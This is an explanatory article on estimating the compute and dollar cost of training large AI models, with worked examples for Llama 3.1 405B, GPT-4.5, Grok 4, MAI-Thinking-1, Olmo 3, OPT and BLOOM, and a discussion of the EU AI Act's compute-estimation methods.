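In March 2024, Meta (2024) described two clusters of 24,576 H100s each, which it used for Llama 3 and for other AI research. The 405-billion-parameter model used up to 16,384 of one cluster's chips, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper. The paper puts the training budget at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model card, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, covers all three sizes of the model and lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the largest. Dividing those hours by the number of chips gives the length of the run:

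30.84 million ÷ 16,384 ≈ 1,882 hours ≈ 78 days

The run probably took longer, because Meta did some of the pretraining on 8,192 chips. If that stage used a quarter of the chip-hours, for example, the whole run lasted 98 days.

The FLOP figure can be reproduced without knowing anything about the hardware. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 15.6 trillion training tokens, and 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion is 3.8 × 10²⁵. With FLOP and chip-hours from separate evidence, an estimator can work out the utilization that connects them:

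**implied utilization = training FLOP ÷ (chip-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s)**

For Llama 3.1 405B:

3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (30.84 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion) ≈ 35%

Meta reports 38–43%, depending on the stage of pretraining. The table shows what an outsider would have estimated from various parts of this information.

| Basis of the estimate | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Error | Implied utilization |
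|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's recorded chip-hours | 30.8 million | $61.7 million | – | 35% |
| 24,576 chips for 78 days | 46.3 million | $92.5 million | +50% | 23% |
| 16,384 chips for 54 days | 21.2 million | $42.5 million | −31% | 50% |
| 24,576 chips for 50 days | 29.5 million | $59.0 million | −4% | 36% |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% | 35.6 million | $71.2 million | +15% | 30% |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% | 26.7 million | $53.4 million | −13% | 40% |
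| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 50% | 21.3 million | $42.7 million | −31% | 50% |

The 50% error comes from counting the whole cluster when the run used at most two-thirds of it. The 54 days cover a part of pretraining that Meta analysed to study breakdowns, and are easy to mistake for the length of the run. Notebookcheck reported that pretraining took 54 days. It also attributed 39.3 million chip-hours to the 405B model, which is Meta's total for all three models. The two figures are incompatible, because using 39.3 million chip-hours in 54 days would take about 30,000 chips, more than the cluster had.

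The estimate with the smallest error has two wrong inputs that almost cancel out. It comes from a table in *On the workflow, opportunities and challenges of developing foundation model in geophysics* (2025), which assumes the run used all 24,576 chips for only 50 days. That is 50% too many chips and about a third too few days. The table's cost of $125 million is still twice the $61.7 million in the first row, because it uses a price of $4.25 per chip-hour.

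A FLOP-based estimate that assumes 40% utilization, the middle of Epoch AI's usual range, gives a cost 13% too low. Using Meta's own figure of 41% for the main configuration with 16,384 chips makes the estimate slightly worse, at 16% too low. The 41% measures how fast the chips worked while they were training and excludes the time when they weren't.

### Hours that cost money and add no FLOP

Over the 54 days that Meta analysed, the job stopped 466 times, or about once every 2.8 hours. Meta planned 47 of those interruptions, for example to update firmware or change the data. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Unexpected stops came every 3.1 hours on average, while Kokolis and colleagues projected one every 1.8 hours for a job of this size on Meta's older A100 clusters.

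In a training run on 16,384 GPUs, a single failed GPU can force the whole job to restart. The job returns to its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state, and repeats the work done since. Repeating that work takes extra chip time, but the formula 6 × parameters × tokens counts the work only once. The formula also leaves out the time spent restarting, when the chips do no training.

Automated tools handled all but three of the interruptions without much human help. Meta kept what it calls effective training time, the share of elapsed time spent on useful training, above 90%. That still allows up to 2.1 million chip-hours to be lost over the 54 days, worth $4.2 million at $2 an hour. The cluster-and-duration method includes this expense if it uses calendar time. A FLOP-based estimate includes it only if the assumed utilization is an average over all the reserved hours, including the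 lost ones.

Lost time explains much of the difference between Meta's 41% and the implied 35%. Losing 10% of the hours would reduce 41% to 37%. Attention could account for the rest, since counting its FLOP the way Nvidia does would raise the implied utilization from 35% to about 38%. Some of the chip-hours may also have gone to post-training, which the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't include. Meta's model card doesn't break down the hours by stage, so the exact contributions are unknown.

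### Why utilization is hard to guess

A utilization figure is hard to interpret without the number format, because an H100's peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit. The chips that trained Llama averaged about 400 trillion FLOP/s each in the main configuration, which is 40% of the 16-bit peak or 20% of the 8-bit peak. An estimator who combined the 40% with the 8-bit peak would get half the correct number of chip-hours.

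A developer who switches to 8-bit training seldom gets the full doubling in speed, because some steps still need higher precision and chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Typical utilization rates from 16-bit runs are therefore probably too high for 8-bit runs, but it is hard to tell by how much when the developer doesn't publish its training speed.

For some older models, even the number format is unknown. MedBERT, a medical language model, trained for one week on a single V100. Epoch AI notes that its training compute could differ by a factor of four depending on the format and on whether the run used the chip's specialised matrix circuits. The run took 168 chip-hours either way, so this uncertainty does not affect the cost estimate.

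Reinforcement learning makes the guess even harder. The model generates its attempts one token at a time, which uses chips inefficiently because they can process many tokens at once. Chips that finish early may sit idle until the longest answers are done. The rule of 6 doesn't fit either, because generating a token requires only a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter, and the developer may discard many of the attempts before training on the rest.

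The FLOP of a training run can be uncertain even when the cost is known. MiniMax used 258,048 H800 chip-hours for the reinforcement learning of M1, at a cost of $0.53 million. At the 5–20% utilization that Denain and Wu assume in their main text, the chips performed between 4.6 × 10²² and 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. At the 1–10% in their appendix, the total could be as low as 9 × 10²¹. The cost is the same throughout this twentyfold range. *Buy versus Build an LLM* also reports that the reinforcement learning of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron took 140,000 H100-hours, or $280,000 at $2 an hour.

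A FLOP-based estimate can miss much of the cost of a complete run, as with Ai2's 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that Ai2 dedicated 1,024 H100s to the project for about 56 days, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model. This is 1.376 million chip-hours, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. The rule gives 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 6.1 trillion tokens listed in *Buy versus Build an LLM*. That would take about 820,000 chip-hours at 40% utilization, 40% fewer than Ai2 reserved.

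Post-training took about nine of the 56 days. Ai2 ran each stage several times with different settings, and an unstable cluster stretched one 18-hour set of trials over several days. Excluding these nine days raises the implied utilization only from 24% to 28%, so during the other 47 days the chips must also have run below 40% of their peak or been idle for some of the time. Evaluations between stages probably explain part of the remaining gap.

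### Checking an estimate with implied utilization

If an estimator has both FLOP and chip-hours for a run, implied utilization is a quick way to catch large mistakes. Utilization above 100% is impossible. For a large 16-bit pretraining run, utilization well above 50% suggests that the estimate has too few chip-hours or too many FLOP. Utilization below about 25% may mean that the estimate includes chips or days that the run didn't use, although a long post-training phase or an unreliable cluster can have the same effect.

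The Llama estimates in the table show how much this check can catch. Counting the whole cluster implies a suspiciously low utilization of 23%. The 54-day mistake gives 50%, which is implausible next to Meta's 38–43% but just within Epoch AI's usual range, so someone without Meta's figures could easily miss it. The estimate with 24,576 chips and 50 days gives 36%, which passes comfortably. The check depends only on the product of chips and hours, so it can't detect two errors that offset each other.

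Developers also define chip-hours differently. *Pythia* (2023), a paper on a family of small research models, reports the time per training step multiplied by the number of steps and the number of chips. This total omits time lost between steps, so an estimate based on it would be lower than the bill for the reserved chips. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 4,977 GPU-hours of allocated cluster time for one stage, including startup and recovery, but its totals exclude discarded runs and retries.

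The implied utilization depends on how hours are counted. Counting them as *Pythia* does gives a figure close to the utilization the chips achieved while training. Counting allocated hours gives a lower figure for the same run, and that lower figure is the right one for converting FLOP into a cost.

*Pythia*'s published total of 136,070 A100-hours is also incomplete because it counts only one model of each size. The team trained every size on two datasets and then had to repeat both sets of runs, so the actual total for the paper was 544,280 A100-hours.

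### When agreement is circular

The check is worth something only if the FLOP and the chip-hours come from different evidence. For closed models they often don't.

The leaked figures for GPT-4, about 25,000 A100s running for 95 days, give 57 million chip-hours. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion FLOP/s, and Epoch AI estimates the training compute at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the implied utilization is 33%. This rate is plausible, but it isn't independent evidence for the leak, because Epoch AI based its estimate on second-hand reports about GPT-4's hardware and training time. Converting those to FLOP requires an assumed utilization, and the division gives back a number close to that assumption. If OpenAI had used half as many chips, the chip-hours and the FLOP estimate would both be double their true values, and the implied utilization would still be 33%.

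The same problem can arise in the other direction when an analyst derives chip-hours from FLOP, assuming 40% utilization, and publishes a cost. A second analyst who divides that cost by the price per chip-hour gets the original chip-hours back, and may mistake them for new evidence about the size of the cluster.

To avoid this, an estimator has to find out where the FLOP figure came from. Epoch AI's database has a field for the estimation method. A figure calculated from the developer's published parameter and token counts, like Llama's, is independent of the cluster. Epoch AI labels estimates such as GPT-4's "speculative", which means the true value could be up to about 31 times higher or lower, at 90% confidence. With a range that wide, agreement with a cost estimate would mean little even if the evidence were independent.

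Epoch AI also estimates compute from benchmark scores. It fits curves to models whose scores and training compute are both known, then uses the curves to estimate a closed model's compute from its scores. In principle this needs no information about hardware, so it can provide a separate check. But a developer with better training methods can get the same scores from less compute. Epoch AI also sometimes combines the result with evidence about the developer's computing resources. The FLOP figure then depends partly on the cluster, so comparing it with a cluster-based estimate is circular again.

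### The European Commission's two approaches

Developers who sell models in the European Union have to make similar calculations about their own runs. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and developers of such models have extra obligations. Reaching that threshold on H100s at 30–50% utilization takes 5.6 to 9.4 million chip-hours, costing $11 million to $19 million at $2 per chip-hour.

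The European Commission (2025) describes two ways to estimate training compute in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025. The first is the hardware-based approach:

**C = N × L × H × U**

Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* the number of chips, *L* the time in seconds, *H* the peak FLOP/s of each chip and *U* the average utilization. For a cluster with mixed chips, *H* is an average weighted by the number of each type. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

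The architecture-based approach multiplies the number of operations in each full pass, forward and backward, by the number of passes during training. For large dense language models, which use every parameter for every token, the Commission gives the approximation 6 × parameters × tokens. In one of its examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

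The Commission also gives the example of a language model that took 370,000 H100-hours to train. It assumes 50% utilization and gets 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At the 35% utilization implied for Llama, the result would be about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. At $2 per H100-hour, the run would cost $740,000 in either case.

Developers may use any method if they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and they must document their assumptions. That margin is narrow for anyone who has to guess the utilization. Assuming 50% utilization for Llama's chip-hours would give 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the true figure is 31% lower, just outside the margin. A developer can measure its own utilization, so its estimate should be more accurate.

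The Commission's figure also covers different work than a cost estimate does. A model's cumulative compute includes generating synthetic training data that isn't publicly available, even samples the developer discards. It need not include evaluations, failed experiments or the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. It also leaves out recomputation, which means calculating intermediate results a second time to save memory. All of that excluded work uses chip time that has to be paid for. The Commission also counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, although an H100 can do 8-bit operations twice as fast. Two runs with the same official compute may therefore cost very different amounts.

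The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. The Commission can request information from developers and fine those who don't comply. But it has promised to protect developers' trade secrets, so a developer can report its training compute to the Commission without outsiders seeing the figure.

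## Estimating GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, with the uncertainty

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called it the company's "largest and best model for chat yet", but OpenAI did not publish its parameter count or the amount of training data. xAI was about as secretive about Grok 4, which it released that July. Newer models have replaced both, but Epoch AI published the inputs to its cost estimates for GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, so readers can redo the arithmetic and see how uncertain the answers are.

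### The inputs for GPT-4.5

Epoch AI gave each input a low and a high value, with a 10% chance that the true value was below the low one and a 10% chance that it was above the high one.

| Input | Low | High | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (H100s) | 40,000 | 100,000 | Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona: satellite images and a third-party estimate |
| Days | 90 | 165 | the run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September |
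| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3 | a general market price of about $2 |

These inputs cover only the final training run. They exclude derisking runs, which test a design at a smaller scale before the company commits to it. OpenAI did several very large ones for GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI used the FLOP-based method for OpenAI's other models of that period, such as GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5 it did not, because it had more evidence about the cluster and the dates than about the training compute.

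The evidence on FLOP was poor. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which it inferred from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true figure. At 40% utilization, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes 45 million H100-hours, or $95 million at $2.12 an hour, the middle of the price range.

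GPT-4.5's training run may have been much larger. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, described the team as "aiming for another 10x jump" after GPT-4, according to *GPT 4.5*, a web page of annotated quotations from an OpenAI discussion of the project. If that means ten times GPT-4's FLOP, the run needed about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 147 million chip-hours, and cost $310 million. But the "10x" may include gains from better training methods, in which case the FLOP count was lower. The two FLOP-based costs differ by a factor of more than three, even with utilization held at 40%.

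The 40% figure is doubtful too. Techzine reported that OpenAI made "aggressive" use of low-precision arithmetic in pretraining, which raises the chips' peak speed by an unknown amount. The speed also changed during the run. One team member recalled that the run was at first projected to finish in something like two years, and that fixing a few problems improved this a lot. These uncertainties don't affect an estimate based on the number of chips and the number of days they ran.

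### How good the evidence is

The chip count has the weakest support of the three inputs. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Goodyear*, a record of the site updated in July 2026, shows only one building operating there in the summer of 2024, with about 29,000 H100-equivalents. The second building opened around January 2025 and brought the total to 58,000. The opening dates come from interpolating between satellite images and could be off by weeks or months. If they are roughly right, Goodyear alone fell short of even the low estimate of 40,000 that summer.

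GPT-4.5 didn't train at Goodyear alone, though. Tootoonchian said in the same discussion that the necessary compute was "not available as part of one cluster", and Techzine also reported that OpenAI used multiple data centers at once. If Goodyear supplied 29,000 chips, other sites must have supplied at least 11,000 to reach the low estimate and 34,000 to reach the middle of the range. That is possible, but the satellite images of Goodyear aren't evidence of it. A run of average length on only 29,000 chips would have cost $180 million.

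"May to September" could mean anything from 93 days (May 31 to September 1) to 152 days (May 1 to September 30), so a range of 90 to 165 days covers nearly every reading and allows for a run that went slightly over. If those dates are right, OpenAI held the finished model for about five months before releasing it, as it had with GPT-4. Counting back 60 days from publication would instead have put the end of training in late December.

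A rental rate is a good basis for estimating OpenAI's costs because the company owned hardly any AI chips in 2024 and trained in Microsoft's data centers. The rate it paid Microsoft is not public, and a close partner buying at this scale may have paid less than the market price. The higher rents of late 2026 don't apply, because the run ended two years earlier.

### Combining the ranges

Epoch AI combined its inputs in a computer simulation. The hand calculation below uses the same three ranges, but its results are not Epoch AI's.

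The first step is to find a middle value for each input. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, the suitable middle is the geometric one, the square root of low times high. It is as many times larger than the low value as it is smaller than the high value. That gives 63,200 chips, 122 days and $2.12:

63,200 chips × 122 days × 24 hours ≈ 185 million chip-hours

185 million chip-hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

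Ordinary averages of the lows and highs would give $482 million, which is 23% more.

The next step is the range. Multiplying the three low values gives $130 million, and multiplying the three high values gives $1.19 billion. Those limits are too wide for an 80% range if the inputs are independent, because they require every input to be low together or high together. The chance that all three inputs are at or below their low values is then one in a thousand. (The cost could also end up under $130 million in other ways, for example with very few chips at an average price. Altogether the chance of that is about 1.4%.)

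A better range needs an assumption about the shape of the uncertainty. Cost estimators often use a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows the familiar bell curve. It suits quantities that can't be negative and that are as likely to be double the middle value as half of it. Taking logarithms also turns multiplication into addition, and when independent uncertainties add, their squares add. The whole calculation then fits on one line:

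**F = exp(½ × √[(ln *r*₁)² + (ln *r*₂)² + (ln *r*₃)²])**

Each *r* is an input's high value divided by its low value. The 80% range for the cost runs from the middle value divided by *F* to the middle value times *F*.

| Input | High ÷ low | Square of its logarithm | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2.50 | 0.84 | 50% |
| Price | 2.00 | 0.48 | 28% |
| Days | 1.83 | 0.37 | 22% |
| Total | | 1.69 | 100% |

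Half the square root of 1.69 is 0.65, so *F* is 1.91. The 80% range is about $205 million to $750 million.

The chip count contributes as much of the variance as the other two inputs together. Knowing the exact count would narrow the range to about $250–620 million, if that count matched the middle value. Knowing the exact dates would narrow it much less, to about $220–700 million.

The cost is as likely to be under $390 million as over it, but it could be hundreds of millions of dollars higher and could not be that much lower without approaching zero. This skew raises the average to about $450 million. The expected total cost of several models is the sum of their averages.

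The estimate also assumes that the inputs are independent. A developer with a fixed amount of training in mind can finish sooner on a larger cluster, so a high chip count would tend to go with fewer days. With a moderate correlation of −0.5 between the two, the range narrows to about $230–670 million. The inputs could also err in the same direction, for example if an analyst who was generally too generous set all three too high. If they moved together perfectly, the 80% range would widen to $130 million to $1.19 billion.

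Correlated errors matter even more when an analyst adds up the costs of several models. In each iteration of their simulation, Denain and Wu drew one chip-hour price and applied it to every model, because they treated the price as a market condition. Drawing a separate price for each model would have let some of the errors cancel and made the total look more certain than it was.

### Comparison with Epoch AI's figures

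The hand calculation comes close to Epoch AI's results. Denain and Wu's share implies that OpenAI's final runs cost $480 million in total, covering GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, the video generator Sora Turbo, the reasoning models and several updates. The models other than GPT-4.5 cost $60–70 million together, assuming the middle of Epoch AI's FLOP range for each, 40% utilization and $2.12 an hour. That leaves roughly $410–420 million for GPT-4.5, within about 7% of $390 million. The match is only approximate because the middle values of lopsided distributions don't add exactly.

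Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) mentions spending "around $200 million" on GPT-4.5's pretraining and $2 million on its post-training. A footnote to that sentence puts the cost of Grok 4 at around $500 million and that of GPT-4.5 at probably slightly less. The footnote is the better guide to what Epoch AI thought the GPT-4.5 run cost, because the $200 million, which is just below the 80% range, seems to be a round number for explaining how pretraining and post-training trade off.

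The benchmark-based estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP is hard to reconcile with 185 million chip-hours, because it implies that the chips ran at only about 10% of their 16-bit peak. That is far too low for a large pretraining run, even one with a slow start. Ten times GPT-4's compute would imply 32%, which is normal. So the benchmark-based estimate is probably several times too low, unless the run used far fewer chips than Epoch AI assumed.

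### If the run had only part of the cluster

Epoch AI's table calls the first input "cluster size", and the calculation so far has charged the run for every chip in it. Suppose instead that the run used between 50% and 90% of the chip-hours, the range suggested earlier for a cluster built around one flagship model. Treating those as another 10th and 90th percentile, the middle share is 0.67:

185 million chip-hours × 0.67 × $2.12 ≈ $263 million

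The 80% range becomes $130 million to $540 million. Including the fourth uncertain input, the allocation share, moves the whole range down by a third but barely widens it in relative terms. The upper end is about four times the lower end, compared with 3.7 times before. An estimator who leaves out the allocation share because it is hard to know is in effect assuming it is 1, and error bars on the other inputs don't correct for that.

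(The log-normal shape fits a share badly, since it allows about a 4% chance that the run used more than the whole cluster. A distribution that stops at 1 would be better, though here it would hardly change the result.)

GPT-4.5 may not need this correction. If the range of 40,000 to 100,000 chips includes only those used for the run, it already accounts for the share. If it includes all the chips at Goodyear, the run may have used only some of them, plus thousands more elsewhere. The $390 million is a fair central estimate only in the first case.

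### Grok 4: two prices for the same hours

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours to train. It inferred this from what was known about Grok 3's training and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up, then priced those hours in two ways.

The rental method used a 90% range of $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric mean, $2.04, by 246 million chip-hours gives $503 million, close to Epoch AI's published median of $490 million.

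The ownership method added depreciation and electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplied that by 2.03 for the rest of the computing equipment, by 1.2 for cooling and power losses, and by about three-quarters because chips seldom draw full power. This comes to 1.28 kilowatts per chip and about 310 gigawatt-hours for the run. At about 12.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the middle value in a range of 8 to 20 cents, electricity for the run cost $39 million. Since the median total was again $490 million, depreciation must account for about $450 million, or $1.83 per chip-hour.

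Both methods that arrive at $490 million start from the same 246 million H100-hours, so they would agree even if that number were wrong. If the true number were 123 million, both would have given about $245 million. Their agreement is evidence that about $2 is a reasonable price for an H100-hour, but it doesn't show how long Grok 4 trained or on how many chips. Epoch AI's estimates of the electricity, water and emissions from training have the same weakness, since they also scale with the hours.

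The match is partly luck, even as a test of the price. The depreciation formula from earlier gives $1.83 an hour for a new chip that cost about $50,000 installed, but by early 2025 the H100 had been available for about 2.2 years. By the same formula, it would have lost half its value before Grok 4's training began, and the ownership cost would be about $260 million. Rental would then cost roughly twice as much as ownership, which is the gap Cottier and colleagues usually found.

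### Whether 246 million hours is plausible

The estimated 246 million chip-hours would take about 102 days on 100,000 chips, or 51 days on 200,000. Colossus 1 reached 200,000 chips in February 2025, around the time of Grok 3's release, and Grok 4 appeared about 140 days later. The cluster could have supplied 670 million chip-hours in that time, of which the estimated run would have used 37%. This is a weak check, because an estimate of 500 million chip-hours would also have fit.

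Implied utilization is a stricter test. Epoch AI puts Grok 4's training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would require 57% of the H100's 16-bit peak over 246 million H100-hours. That is suspiciously high, particularly for a model with a lot of reinforcement learning. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could explain it, since the same speed is only 29% of the 8-bit peak. But if xAI trained in 16-bit arithmetic at a more usual 40%, the run needed 351 million hours and cost about $700 million at $2 an hour. The test is inconclusive because the FLOP and hour estimates both depend largely on the same vague statements from xAI.

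The assumed scale-up from Grok 3 is just as uncertain. Epoch AI lists Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so 5 × 10²⁶ would be an increase of only 9%. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said at the launch that it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. The effect on total compute depends on how much reinforcement learning Grok 3 had. The table assumes that both models had the same amount of pretraining.

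| Grok 3's reinforcement learning, as a share of its pretraining compute | Increase in total compute from Grok 3 to Grok 4 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 43% |
| 10% | 82% |

A 9% increase is therefore plausible if Grok 3's reinforcement learning used very little compute. If it used 10% as much as pretraining, Grok 4 took nearly twice as much compute as Grok 3, and the increase in chip-hours was even larger because generating answers leaves chips idle some of the time.

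The Grok 4 estimate also depends on Grok 3's chip-hours, and Grok 3's pretraining could have lasted anywhere from about 50 to 125 days. With 100,000 chips, that is 118 to 300 million chip-hours. Adding 9% gives 128 to 326 million for Grok 4, or about $260–650 million at $2 per chip-hour. An increase of more than 9% would raise both ends of this range.

If xAI built Grok 4 on Grok 3's pretraining, most of these hours are also part of Grok 3's total, so adding the two models' costs would count them twice.

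Epoch AI's range for the rental price reflects none of this and extends only about 8% on either side. Multiplying it by a fixed 246 million hours gives $467–541 million, which looks precise because it leaves out the uncertainty in the hours, the input most likely to be wrong. Epoch AI warns of "significant uncertainty" in the hours but doesn't quantify it.

### Error ranges for estimates in general

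Cottier and colleagues quantified the uncertainty by assigning a range to every input in their cost model, drawing random values from those ranges many times, and scaling the results so that the median was 1. They widened the ranges where data were thin. For example, they gave the server factor of 1.64 a 90% range of 1.3 to 2.1, much wider than the spread of the three ratios behind it.

The 90% range for amortized cost plus energy was 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for models trained on GPUs, and 0.2 to 5 times for those trained on TPUs. On this basis, the cost of GPT-4, estimated at $40 million, could be anywhere from $12 million to $160 million.

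Most of that uncertainty comes from the chip-hours, which are uncertain by a factor of three, and the GPU prices, which are uncertain by a factor of two. Combining just these two in the same kind of calculation as for GPT-4.5 gives an overall factor of 3.7, nearly the whole published range, with chip-hours responsible for about 70% of the variance. For a model trained on TPUs, the chip price is as serious a problem as the chip-hours, because it is uncertain by a factor of four.

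Applying the factor of three to Grok 4's hours and keeping Epoch AI's narrow price range gives a 90% range of about $160 million to $1.5 billion. The price contributes less than 1% of the variance, so knowing xAI's hardware costs exactly would barely narrow the range.

The GPT-4.5 range looks tighter partly because it is an 80% range. A 90% range would run from $170 million to $900 million, a factor of 2.3 either way. Some of the improvement over Cottier and colleagues' general figure is real, because a rental-based estimate needs no purchase price and Epoch AI had looked into this run, but some is probably overconfidence. The later Goodyear record puts the site's capacity below a lower limit that was supposed to have only a 10% chance of being too high, and the case for 40,000 chips or more now depends on sites that the evidence for the estimate didn't cover.

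### A 2026 model with published inputs

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a reasoning model in enough detail to make a similar estimate on newer chips. Microsoft AI pretrained the underlying base model on 8,192 GB200 GPUs. The model has 35 billion active parameters, and it trained on 30 trillion tokens and then on another 3.55 trillion in an intermediate phase with more mathematics and code. The rule from the previous section gives the FLOP:

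6 × 35 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The chips ran at about 20% of a 16-bit peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s, so each performed 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour and the training took 3.9 million chip-hours. Microsoft AI measured that utilization over training steps, which excludes time when the job was stopped. Allowing 10% for lost time, as in Meta's Llama run, raises the total to about 4.3 million chip-hours, or 22 days on all 8,192 chips.

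The uncertainty here is mostly in the price. Microsoft operates the cluster itself. Depreciation and electricity for a similar chip at Colossus 2 come to $3.15 an hour, and at that rate the training cost about $14 million. At the November 2026 rental price of $9.52 an hour for a B200, it would cost $41 million. Reinforcement learning would add to either figure. Microsoft AI used it to train three specialist models, one each for science, coding and helpfulness, then merged them and trained the result further.

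Microsoft has indicated that it trained the model at Goodyear, according to Epoch AI's record of the site. By September 2025, Goodyear had grown to 205,000 H100-equivalents. The 8,192 GB200s are equivalent to about 20,500 H100s, so if the run took place after that expansion, it used about a tenth of the site. In that case, an outsider working only from satellite images and the correct dates would have estimated a cost about ten times too high.

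## How close the estimates come to reported costs

OpenAI and xAI have not published what GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 cost to train, so nobody outside the companies can check the estimates above. A fair test requires a run for which the developer has reported both the hardware it used and the money it spent, without calculating one from the other. If a developer got its cost by multiplying its chip-hours by $2, an outsider who does the same will get the same figure, even if the developer spent a different amount.

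Some reported costs are themselves estimates, calculated by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed price. Dividing the reported cost by the reported chip-hours often reveals this. DeepSeek-V3's cost comes to exactly $2.00 per chip-hour because that is the rental price DeepSeek assumed. An actual bill, with discounts, storage and partly used rental months, would rarely come to such a round number.

Many developers never get a bill for a single run. A company that owns its chips paid for them long before the run, and its electricity bill covers everything in the building. A company that rents usually reserves a cluster for months or years, and its invoices cover the whole reservation. The price is also normally confidential. To test their method, Cottier and colleagues looked for models with both figures and found only two.

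### OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B

Both models date from 2022 and are long obsolete. OPT-175B was a Meta team's attempt to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3, and BLOOM-176B was a multilingual model from the BigScience research collaboration.

| | OPT-175B | BLOOM-176B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported hardware use | 793.5 hours on the whole cluster | 1,161,261 A100-hours |
| Reported or implied cost | $1.98 million | about $1.2 million |
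| Estimate from rental prices | $1.5 million (24% too low) | $1.99 million (66% too high) |
| Estimate from amortized hardware and energy | $0.7 million (65% too low) | $0.8–0.9 million (25–33% too low) |

The $1.98 million figure for OPT is itself an estimate, the number of hours multiplied by a cluster cost of about $2,500 an hour that Meta's engineers mentioned in their training logbook. For the same cluster, the rental estimate works out to about $1,890 an hour and the amortized estimate to about $880. Cottier and colleagues thought that either their own rate was too low or the logbook's rough figure was too high.

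BLOOM's training cost has to be estimated from the project's €3 million grant, which also paid for experiments and smaller versions of the model. The final run of the largest model used 37.24% of the project's energy, and the same share of the grant is about $1.2 million. This assumes that cost was proportional to energy use, which seems reasonable because smaller models account for about 63% of the project's compute in a separate calculation in the paper.

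Compared with the full grant, the rental estimate would look about a third too low instead of two-thirds too high. BLOOM's model page lists another figure, the "equivalent of $2–5M in cloud computing" including preliminary experiments. Taking 37% of that gives $0.7–1.9 million. This range is wide enough to include the amortized estimate, and it only just excludes the rental one.

(The paper gives the amortized estimate for BLOOM as $0.8 million in one sentence and $900,000 a few lines later, without explaining the difference. Both are too low by a similar amount.)

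The rental price came closer to the reported cost for OPT, and the amortized price came closer for BLOOM. Two cases are too few to show which price is better to use, and the difference may only reflect who was paying. If $2,500 was what a cloud company charged Meta, it included overheads that an amortized estimate leaves out. The value of BLOOM's research grant may have been closer to the cost of running the machine.

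All the estimates fall within the paper's 90% range for amortized cost, but this is a lenient test, because most of that range allows for uncertainty in chip-hours, which the developers had published in these cases. The amortized estimate for OPT was off by a factor of 2.8, more than the factor of two that the paper allows for uncertainty in GPU prices.

Because the hours are known, the tests measure almost only the accuracy of the hourly price. They provide very little evidence about the cluster-and-duration method as outsiders normally use it, when they have to guess the chip count, the share of the cluster allocated to the run, and the run's dates.

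A harder test is to estimate BLOOM's cost without knowing how long it trained. BLOOM used 384 A100s, so its chip-hours amount to about 126 days. An outsider who knew the cluster size but not the dates, and used the paper's default of 33 days, would get 304,000 chip-hours, about a quarter of the true number. At the same rental price, the estimated cost would be $520,000, which is 57% too low. The error would be even larger if the rental price weren't too high. The default would have been accurate for OPT, which trained for 793.5 hours, or 33 days, but this is weak evidence for the rule because OPT may well be one of the models from which the paper took its median.

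### Olmo 3: good hardware records and an assumed price

Ai2's *Olmo 3* also gives chips, days and dollars, but its $2.75 million is another figure calculated by multiplying H100-hours by $2. Ai2 emphasised elapsed days because it considered them more representative than the single dollar figure developers usually quote.

So Olmo 3 can't test the price. It is much better for testing the hours, because Ai2 describes what the chips were doing.

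The main phase of pretraining ran on 512 chips for about 9.5 days and then on 1,024 chips for 35 days:

(512 × 9.5 × 24) + (1,024 × 35 × 24) ≈ 977,000 chip-hours

Ai2 also reports that each chip processed 1,960 tokens a second. At that speed, the 5.5 trillion tokens in this phase would have taken 779,000 chip-hours. The other 198,000, a fifth of the total, went to crashes, restarts and other engineering trouble. Even an outsider who knew the token count and the exact training speed, which is far more than outsiders usually know, would have underestimated this phase's chip-hours by 20%.

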